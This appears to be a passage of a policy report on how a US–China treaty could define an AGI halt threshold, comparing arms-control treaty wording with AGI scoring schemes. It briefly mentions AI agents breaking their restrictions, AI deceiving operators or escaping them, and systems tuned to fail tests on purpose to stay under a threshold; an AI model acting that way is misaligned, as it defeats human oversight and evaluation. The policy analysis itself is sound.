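Lawyers distinguish exact rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, from looser standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Legislators decide in advance what a rule requires, while a court decides afterward what a standard required. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. On that reasoning, a halt trigger should probably be a standard, since it might fire only once, on a system unlike any before it. But this assumes a court whose decisions both sides accept, and the United States and China have no such court for AI.

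Rules also fail when lawmakers pick the wrong features. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular models and characteristics, and limited new magazines to ten rounds. Hernández praises it for defining what it banned. A commenter who shoots guns replies that much of the law regulated how a rifle looked, while some more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Both can be right, since owners knew fairly well what the law banned, but the banned features were only loosely connected to deaths. A treaty that banned AI above a certain exam score could fail in the same way.

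Vague standards can be hard to evade when one authority has the final say. A commenter who works in Tokyo says that Japan's tax authority keeps its limits ambiguous on purpose and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions. Hernández doubts that this would work for AI without strict liability (liability regardless of fault) and expects companies to move their most dangerous projects abroad. The approach has a more basic problem between rival states, because neither would give the other the final say.

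One commenter proposes combining the two approaches. American and Chinese leaders would publish a long list of forbidden activities, ban any new route to superintelligence as well, and threaten violators with a joint military strike. Hernández thinks this is "actually how it fails", because whatever the leaders feel, the signed text ends up with company lawyers whose job is to find a way around it. She adds that experts who worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI told her that companies' feedback kept weakening it. Her objection is good against a treaty that relies on companies to restrain themselves, but weaker against one backed by a credible threat of force, because finding a loophole wouldn't protect a company's data centre from a strike.

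A clear rule still has to be enforced. In the LessWrong discussion of *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a commenter recalls that people exported strong encryption even though American export controls made it illegal.

### What nuclear agreements define

Hernández's main evidence for exact thresholds comes from arms control, but the treaty texts support her less than she thinks. She says that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning zero-yield tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems above 500 kg and 300 km.

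The figures for plutonium and uranium are what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls "significant quantities". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines one as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Inspectors use the figure to plan their work so that they would notice if that much material went missing. The figure does not limit what a country may own, and Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium. A non-nuclear state that took just 1 kg, far below the figure, from its power programme to make a bomb would still break its safeguards agreement. The 25 kg figure for uranium covers only the uranium-235 in the metal, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%.

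Comprehensive safeguards agreements forbid diversion, which the glossary defines as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what a government wanted the plutonium for. An AI agreement could apply the same idea to chips, so that a government that could not account for 50,000 of them would be in breach, whatever it had trained.

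Even the number that inspectors use involves politics. George Moore notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at member states' expense. The IAEA's 2001 glossary carried a notice that it had "no legal status" and should not be used to adjudicate problems of definition.

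The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is even less exact. Article I, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and doesn't define either term. The phrase "zero yield" comes from outside the article and, according to the Arms Control Association, rests on the negotiating record and a proposal President Clinton made in August 1995.

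The omission of a definition was deliberate. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1997) and a State Department analysis, part of which is available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. According to the analysis, the United States thought a definition was unnecessary and probably problematic. The analysis instead lists examples of activities that would stay legal, including laser fusion, power reactors and "subcritical" experiments on plutonium. Some of these activities release nuclear energy, so the zero-yield standard never ruled out every such release. The United States held 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014. It justifies them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, on the grounds that they cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

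Negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define and too costly to verify. That counts against the idea that nuclear treaties work by banning precursors. Hernández could fairly answer that a test is a precursor, since developing new warheads is much harder without one.

The missing definition has let American critics of the treaty argue for years that Russia might read it as allowing very small explosions. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty now seem to agree on the meaning. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2016 the five stated that any nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the association's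 *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

The newest dispute is mostly about facts, so a sentence defining "nuclear explosion" would not have helped. In a speech that the Conference on Disarmament circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a "yield producing" test on 22 June 2020 and Russia of "supercritical" tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself. Both would break the ban as the five understand it, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, confirm that supercritical tests would violate a zero-yield treaty. China's ambassador denied the accusation against China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The treaty's monitoring body, CTBTO (2026), had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020, but its network can identify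 explosions only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, and it could not determine the cause. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which nine states are still holding up.

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that supplier countries began in 1987. Its members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but they may build such missiles for themselves. The limit did encourage designs that fell just below it. For years India and Russia advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile, and they extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016.

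The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better example for Hernández. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them under inspection. The treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute over one Russian missile. The United States said Russia had tested it beyond 500 km, and Russia said its maximum range was 480 km. The limit was exact enough that nobody argued about its meaning, as Hernández wants, but neither government believed the other's measurements.

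### Bans by purpose, and a ban without a definition

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sets no numerical limits. Article I forbids holding microbes and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on whether it is kept for making vaccines or weapons. This wording also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972, which a list of banned organisms could not have included. But the convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. More exact wording would hardly have helped, because the programme was illegal on any reading of the convention.

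The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon. It also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to monitor, and an organisation administers both the ban and the lists. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the general ban already covered them. Member states added them to the lists the following year. This combination of a general ban and lists that can be updated may be the most useful precedent for AI, where new methods appear much faster than new nerve agents.

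Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and spent the following decade without agreeing on a definition. The US Department of Defense counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which includes some existing air defences. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it would evolve in ways that exceeded human expectations. A government could ban weapons that met this definition and still build the autonomous weapons its army wanted. The Future of Life Institute's wording sets such a high bar that a government could likewise ban what it describes and still build the AI systems it wanted.

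### When vagueness is tolerable

Precise definitions alone don't explain which of these agreements worked. It also seems to matter whether the parties wanted the same result, whether inspectors could examine the banned object, and whether an institution could interpret the text.

| Agreement | How it defines the forbidden thing | Shared interest | Inspectable object | Body that interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
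| Nuclear safeguards | By purpose | Strong in most states | Yes, by weighing and sampling | IAEA |
| Nuclear test ban | Leaves "explosion" undefined | Fairly strong, now weakening | Yes for larger blasts | Limited until entry into force |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Exact range | Strong in 1987, weak by 2019 | Yes, though range is harder to check | The parties themselves |
| Biological weapons | By purpose | Strong on paper | Barely | None with inspectors |
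| Chemical weapons | By purpose, plus lists | Strong in most states | Yes for declared sites | A standing organisation |
| Autonomous weapons | No agreed definition | Weak | Barely, since the autonomy is in software | None |

Six cases are too few to separate the causes, especially since a government that wants an agreement will probably also accept inspectors. Still, vague wording has survived best where at least two of the three causes were present. The ban on biological weapons relied on little besides a presumed shared interest, which the Soviet Union turned out not to have.

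A general-capability trigger would start in a fairly weak position. The interest states share is mostly in preventing AI that nobody can control. A model's abilities are harder to examine than plutonium, partly because extra training or better tools can change them within days. No international body yet has the authority to rule on whether a system has crossed the threshold. The wording therefore has to be more precise than the test ban's, and Hernández is mostly right about AI, even though her precedents don't show it.

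A treaty could follow the chemical weapons model, which combines a broad ban to cover surprises with an exact annex to decide ordinary cases. One of Hernández's commenters would deliberately make the first version too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves. That is sensible when too narrow a definition could be fatal, but narrowing it later requires both sides to agree again, and a government that is behind in AI might prefer to keep the broad version.

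Negotiators could also copy what the Americans did in 1995 and agree on examples before they sign. They could record in the annex which of the previous section's invented systems the treaty forbids, considering cases such as the human equal, the uneven system and the expert in hacking, virology and AI design. If the two delegations can't agree about the uneven system while it is hypothetical, they are unlikely to agree once an American company owns it.

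## Choosing the human standard: the Levels of AGI scheme

Delegations deciding whether a treaty covers an AI system that equals humans must first agree on which humans to compare it with. The best-known scheme that addresses this is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sort AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover.

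### The grid

A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the Levels of AGI paper.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
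| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of adults who have the relevant skill, so inspectors would compare its English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The September 2025 version of the paper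 renames level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but keeps the 2023 ratings, so "none yet" is not an assessment of today's models.

*Levels of AGI* calls its placings approximate, and some are hard to reconcile with its definitions. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although the scheme is supposed to compare systems with people who have the skill. It places Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, only at level 4, perhaps because Kasparov won one of the six games. The definition of level 5 doesn't specify whether a system has to win the match or every game. If the comparison can shift from "skilled adults" to "most people" within one paper, negotiators with a stake in the answer will probably shift it too.

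### The principles and the autonomy scale

The grid follows from six principles that the authors think any definition of AGI should meet:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike thinking don't matter.
2. Count both the range of tasks and the quality of the work.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
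4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system qualifies once it has shown the ability, even if nobody has released it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than standard benchmarks.
6. Define steps along the way instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle suits a halt well, because inspectors could act on a model that is still in the laboratory. The third prevents a developer from arguing that a highly capable system is exempt because it cannot do physical tasks such as cooking. The fifth is harder to apply, because *Levels of AGI* expects the most realistic tasks to be open-ended and to need human judgement, and American and Chinese judges might grade the same business plan differently.

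A separate scale describes how much people leave to the AI. At autonomy level 0, people do everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant that contributes when asked, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that works alone. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but developers can choose to stay at lower ones.

Autonomy is a poor threshold for a halt because a company can turn a model from a consultant into an agent without retraining it. The top autonomy level also assumes that the agent does what people want without continuous oversight. The OpenAI agents that broke their restrictions in July 2026 would arguably not reach it, although they are what worries Sanders and Casar.

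### Which level could be the halt line

Chatbots had already reached level 1 by 2023, so a treaty would have to set its trigger at one of the other four levels. A trigger at level 5 would come too late to prevent superintelligence, because the scheme defines superintelligence as a general system at level 5.

A trigger set at level 4 would give little or no warning. Morris and colleagues expect many of the extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, to emerge at levels 4 and 5. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is about how to build level 4 systems without severe harm, so the company would presumably resist a treaty that stopped it at level 2.

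A threshold at level 2 would leave some lead time, but it would cover many useful products. A system that matched the median bookkeeper, translator and programmer is roughly what AI companies want to sell. "Levels of AGI" attributes risks below level 3 mostly to what people do with AI, though it also predicts that Competent AGI would bring rapid social change. Level 2 is also a higher bar than "competent" suggests. Nobody is as good as the median accountant at accounting, the median chemist at chemistry and the median translator at translation, so a general system at level 2 would already have a wider range than any living person.

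Level 3 looks like the natural compromise, but one new model could jump most of the way from level 2 to level 4. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, express a model's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

On a visual reasoning test, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, which is 0.47 above it. If human scores follow a normal distribution, that is a move from about the 15th percentile to the 68th. A gain of the same size would take a system from the median to the 93rd percentile, past the level 3 cut-off. In mathematics, however, the two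 models differed by only 0.3 standard deviations, which would take a system from the median to the 62nd percentile. A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, so its level would usually rise more slowly than its fastest-improving skill.

A system's level is also only a floor on its abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that a system at the Competent level with much stronger abilities in a few areas might bring risks that people expected only at higher levels. If one of those areas is AI research, a halt at level 3 could come later than Scher and colleagues want. Level 2 is the safer choice for them, despite the false alarms.

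### One score, three verdicts

The levels mean little until the treaty specifies which people the system is compared with. Suppose inspectors hide 100 errors in a set of company accounts and a system finds 70. They give the same test to three groups of people, whose scores (invented for this example) follow a normal distribution.

| Reference group | Average | Standard deviation | System's z-score | System's percentile | Verdict |
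|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working accountants | 66 | 10 | 0.40 | 66th | Competent |
| All adults | 40 | 18 | 1.67 | 95th | Expert |
| Leading fraud investigators | 84 | 6 | −2.33 | 1st | Below Competent |

A government that wants the halt will cite the comparison with all adults, while a government that owns the system will cite the comparison with fraud investigators, and both can quote the test result accurately.

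Google DeepMind has used more than one human comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) replace "skilled adults" with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would test people and AI on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. An AI system would then get a percentile for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample and probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers everything people can do.

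This method gives inspectors a clearer procedure than the original levels, but they could not yet carry it out, because the authors find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the missing tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses yet another reference group, the well-educated adult.

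Morris, Altman and colleagues use two human comparison groups in one worked example. They compare Gemini's mathematics score with an "expert" average from contestants in an American competition for strong high-school students, and its visual reasoning score with that of people in general. They offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, but in a treaty, averaging the two z-scores would hide that one comparison was much harder than the other.

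### What the treaty would have to fix

"Skilled" needs a definition for each task. In accounting, it could mean anyone who has taken a course, anyone paid to do the work, or anyone with a licence. A fixed level of schooling is easier to check, but it would select different groups in different countries. Most American adults have finished upper secondary school, while fewer than half of Chinese adults have, so requiring that level would select a more exceptional group in China.

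Sample size matters most when estimating the top percentiles of human skill. If inspectors test 100 randomly chosen accountants, the chance that none of them belongs to the best 1% is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A system could therefore beat all 100 and still fall short of level 4. With 1,000 accountants, about ten would belong to the top 1%, which would make the cut-off much easier to estimate. But testing 1,000 people on each of 200 specialised tasks would require 200,000 sittings, and for some tasks, such as designing advanced AI chips, inspectors might struggle to find 1,000 willing experts.

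Level 5 is even harder to verify, because it requires outperforming all humans, and nobody can test them all. Burnell and colleagues don't use even the best score in their sample as a standard, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

Developers often leave out the details about human test-takers that a treaty would need. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI that interprets images. Only 49 reported a human baseline (the scores of people who took the same test), and only one of those stated a time limit. A treaty annex could draw on *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use.

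The tools people are allowed to use can change a system's rating as much as the choice of people to compare it with. If the working accountants may use an AI assistant and their average rises from 66 to 78, the system's score of 70 falls from the 66th percentile to about the 21st, and the system no longer counts as competent. Morris and colleagues see a case for allowing such help on some tasks. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues want people to have at least the tools the AI will use.

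Both positions are reasonable for judging products but dangerous for triggering a halt. Each improvement in AI would raise the scores of the people using it, so the threshold would rise as systems approached it. A treaty should probably require testing people once, without AI, and keeping that baseline. Retesting them later could lower the standard, because people who rely on AI may lose skills. One entry in the annex might read "the median score of 1,000 licensed accountants, half from each country, tested in 2027 with a spreadsheet and no AI".

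The task list is harder to fix in advance. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. They also note that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A government trying to avoid a halt could keep proposing such tasks. A fixed list would prevent this, but developers could train a system to do well on it, or to fail just enough of it to stay below the threshold. The two sides could instead fix the types of task and let a joint body write new, secret questions for each test.

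The paper also doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". It first suggests that a system can reach a level by passing "the majority" of the tasks at that level, then that the required share will probably be "a very high percentage" but not 100%. A system that reaches the skilled median on 140 of 200 tasks passes under a simple majority rule but fails under a 90% rule. The paper calls the right share an open research question, but negotiators writing a treaty have to choose one before that question is answered. They also have to decide how to count and weight the tasks, but they have to settle the human standard first.

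### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has used a five-stage scale without percentiles. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reports that an internal document reproduced by Bloomberg lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid in invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do an organisation's work. Quartz adds that reasoners would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools, and that agents could act on a user's behalf for several days.

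Inspectors could time the several-day requirement, which makes it easier to check than percentiles. But the reported stages have no pass marks, and systems need not reach them in order. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, already aids invention but is not an agent and cannot hold a conversation. "Organisation" could mean a small shop or a multinational. The published descriptions also don't make clear where superintelligence would sit on the scale, a question raised in Fortune (2024).

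Borrowing a label from any of these scales is risky because another scale may define it differently. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (September 2026) uses "competent AGI" for the first of its four stages, in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. The Google DeepMind level of the same name requires median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks. A treaty that forbade "competent AGI" without defining it could mean either.

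### Definitions by economic value

The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", is appealing for a treaty because wages and prices give negotiators a way to weight tasks. Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that the definition seems to require companies to deploy a system before anyone can tell whether it qualifies. Inspectors could avoid the second problem by testing whether a system could do the work. Negotiators would also have to decide whether physical work counts. If it does, the threshold might not be met until robots can do jobs such as plumbing, even though a system could take over AI research without robots.

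Prices create another problem. Morris, Altman and colleagues point out that the economic value of a task varies with time and place and will probably change as companies adopt AI. Suppose cognitive work is worth $100 billion a year and AI meets the definition by outperforming people at tasks worth $60 billion. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, to $6 billion, while the remaining human work is still worth $40 billion. AI now outperforms people at only $6 billion of the $46 billion total, or 13%, although it has lost no abilities. Negotiators could prevent this by valuing every task at the prices of a fixed year before the treaty, as statisticians do when they correct for inflation.

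A test based on profit would be unreliable even if it used fixed prices. One definition collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts a system as AGI once it generates $100 billion in profits. A company could stay below that threshold for years by cutting its prices or spending the money on more chips.

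## Scoring a system with human cognitive tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025, revised December 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It looks at mental abilities instead of profit because a product can make billions of dollars without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. The paper scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

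### A theory of human abilities

The tests follow Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a century of test results. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain this pattern. Later researchers gave people large sets of tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually good at folding them too, but not especially good at spelling, the two shape tests probably draw on a shared ability.

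The theory arranges the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities and sort the rest into ten domains. Kevin McGrew, who helped build the theory, is one of those colleagues.

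Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real thing in the brain or just a useful summary of test scores. Treaty drafters could ignore that argument, because the AGI score is a sum of scores for the broad abilities and doesn't include *g*.

### Ten domains and two models

Each domain is worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8% | 9% |
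| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Watch a long film and answer questions about it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
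| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Respond as soon as an arrow points left or right | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A domain score is the sum of points for narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system earns:

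- 2 points for deduction, if it gets 86% on a logic test, which is the human level.
- Up to 4 points for induction, using Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a grid. Puzzles shown as pictures and puzzles described in words each carry 2 points. In either format a system gets 1 point from the 50th human percentile and 2 from the 90th.
- 2 points for understanding what other people know and believe.
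- 1 point for planning.
- 1 point for adaptation, if it makes fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

GPT-5 earned 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 points.

Many of the points are all or nothing. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which is reading clock faces, so a system that scored 95% on the other four and 79% on the clocks would get neither point. Other items have no pass mark. One is whether a synthetic voice sounds "natural and not robotic", and the paper accepts that different people could score the same system differently. The paper's score for GPT-5 also changed, from 58%, the figure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports, to 57%. A one-point difference hardly matters in research, but it could decide whether a company has to stop work.

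The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require the 90th percentile in induction and, for science, the top grade in two subjects on American exams for advanced high-school students. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing AGI tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Before adopting the score, negotiators would probably want several hundred graduates to take the whole test to see how many reach 100%.

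The tests' content would be a problem for a treaty with China. The exams are American, 3 of the 10 points for reading and writing are for English usage, and the paper acknowledges that its examples are not culturally neutral. The two sides could use a Chinese version instead, but they would have to show that it was equally hard.

### The missing memory and the gaps since 2025

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, mostly through gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, because they stopped learning when their training ended and began each session afresh. To test long-term memory, examiners might tell a system about some fictional people or teach it a cipher, then start a new session and see what it remembers after the equivalent of two days or a week.

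Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from their paper in November.

Some of the gaps have clearly narrowed, though. Hendrycks and colleagues link their induction test to ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles. In early 2026 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Hendrycks and colleagues link adaptation to the third version, which gives the player an unfamiliar game without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% on it in March, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). That figure was probably out of date by July, since the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the new model's result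 "scandalously bad and scandalously good".

Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott went through the remaining gaps one by one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test that requires a rate under 5% to pass, and it did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly everything except long-term storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

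### Where a halt line could go

A halt at 100% would not happen until the system passed the tests of its weakest ability. Keeping a musical beat is worth 1 point, so a company could leave that out, sell a model that did everything else, and stay at 99% indefinitely. The score also doesn't measure improvement beyond the pass mark. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and Alberto writes that refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős is now "a piece of cake" for the newest models, but those models would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5.

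A lower threshold needs a justification, and the paper doesn't give one. Khoja and Hiscott use 95% for their forecast without explaining why that number matters. Systems with the same score can also have very different abilities. Two systems could both score 90%, one because it is deaf and the other because it has no long-term memory, and be perfect otherwise. The deaf system could do most office work by email and improve every week, while the other wouldn't remember its colleagues the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the second case and sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, but that doesn't give a treaty a yes-or-no test.

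The lead time is also hard to predict. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the score rose by about one point a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, and a threshold of 90% would give roughly ten months' warning. But two models are very weak evidence for a trend, and the last ten points could come in a single release, for example if memory is the final gap and someone solves it.

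### Whether human tests work on machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test designed for people may not measure the same trait in an AI model, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

They describe the score on a test item as

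X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, α is a constant for that item, and ε is chance. Comparing two groups fairly requires "measurement invariance", which means that members of both groups with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. Nobody can take this for granted between people and machines.

A picture puzzle that tests reasoning in people may mostly test visual perception in a model. Raven's matrices are a good example, although Sühr and colleagues don't use them. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as verbal descriptions rather than pictures. They also mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic. The models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

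There is some evidence that models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as people do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models' scores on several benchmarks and found that nearly all rose together. For models from 2023 and early 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. For models after September 2024, it accounted for 64%, but that figure comes from only four models, so the fall may not be real. Even the high figures are hard to interpret, because newer models are better at almost everything and companies train them on similar data, which would produce the same pattern without any shared ability.

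Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept the objection. They say that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI, and they don't treat Raven's matrices as a strong sign of a system's overall intelligence. A defender could go further and say that a treaty doesn't need to rely on a hidden trait. It could simply forbid systems that do everything on the list, just as a driving test checks whether someone can park.

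That works if the tasks themselves are dangerous, but tasks such as remembering a limerick are not. They matter to a decision to halt development only if they predict something else, such as whether the system could run a company or escape its operators, and showing that takes the kind of validation Sühr and colleagues ask for. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a test can give consistent results without measuring what its designers intended. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality failed to match their behaviour in later tasks. Those tests measure attitudes, though, and tests of ability may transfer better.

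Another critic thinks the list leaves something out. The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* describes GPT-5 making a requested change and then, when asked, calling it a terrible idea. The critic admits that nobody has defined what is missing, so a treaty could not test for it.

### Weights, tools and leaked questions

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory still gets 9 points for speed, although having no memory is a much more serious failing than being slow. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

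The choice of weights makes a large difference. If long-term storage counts for 20% and the other nine domains share the rest equally, GPT-5 falls from 57% to 51%. If hearing and speed don't count, it rises to 60%. On the first four domains alone, which cover much of what office workers do, it scores 36 out of 40, or 90%. The weights within the domains are even odder as a basis for halting AI development. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, while planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth 1 each.

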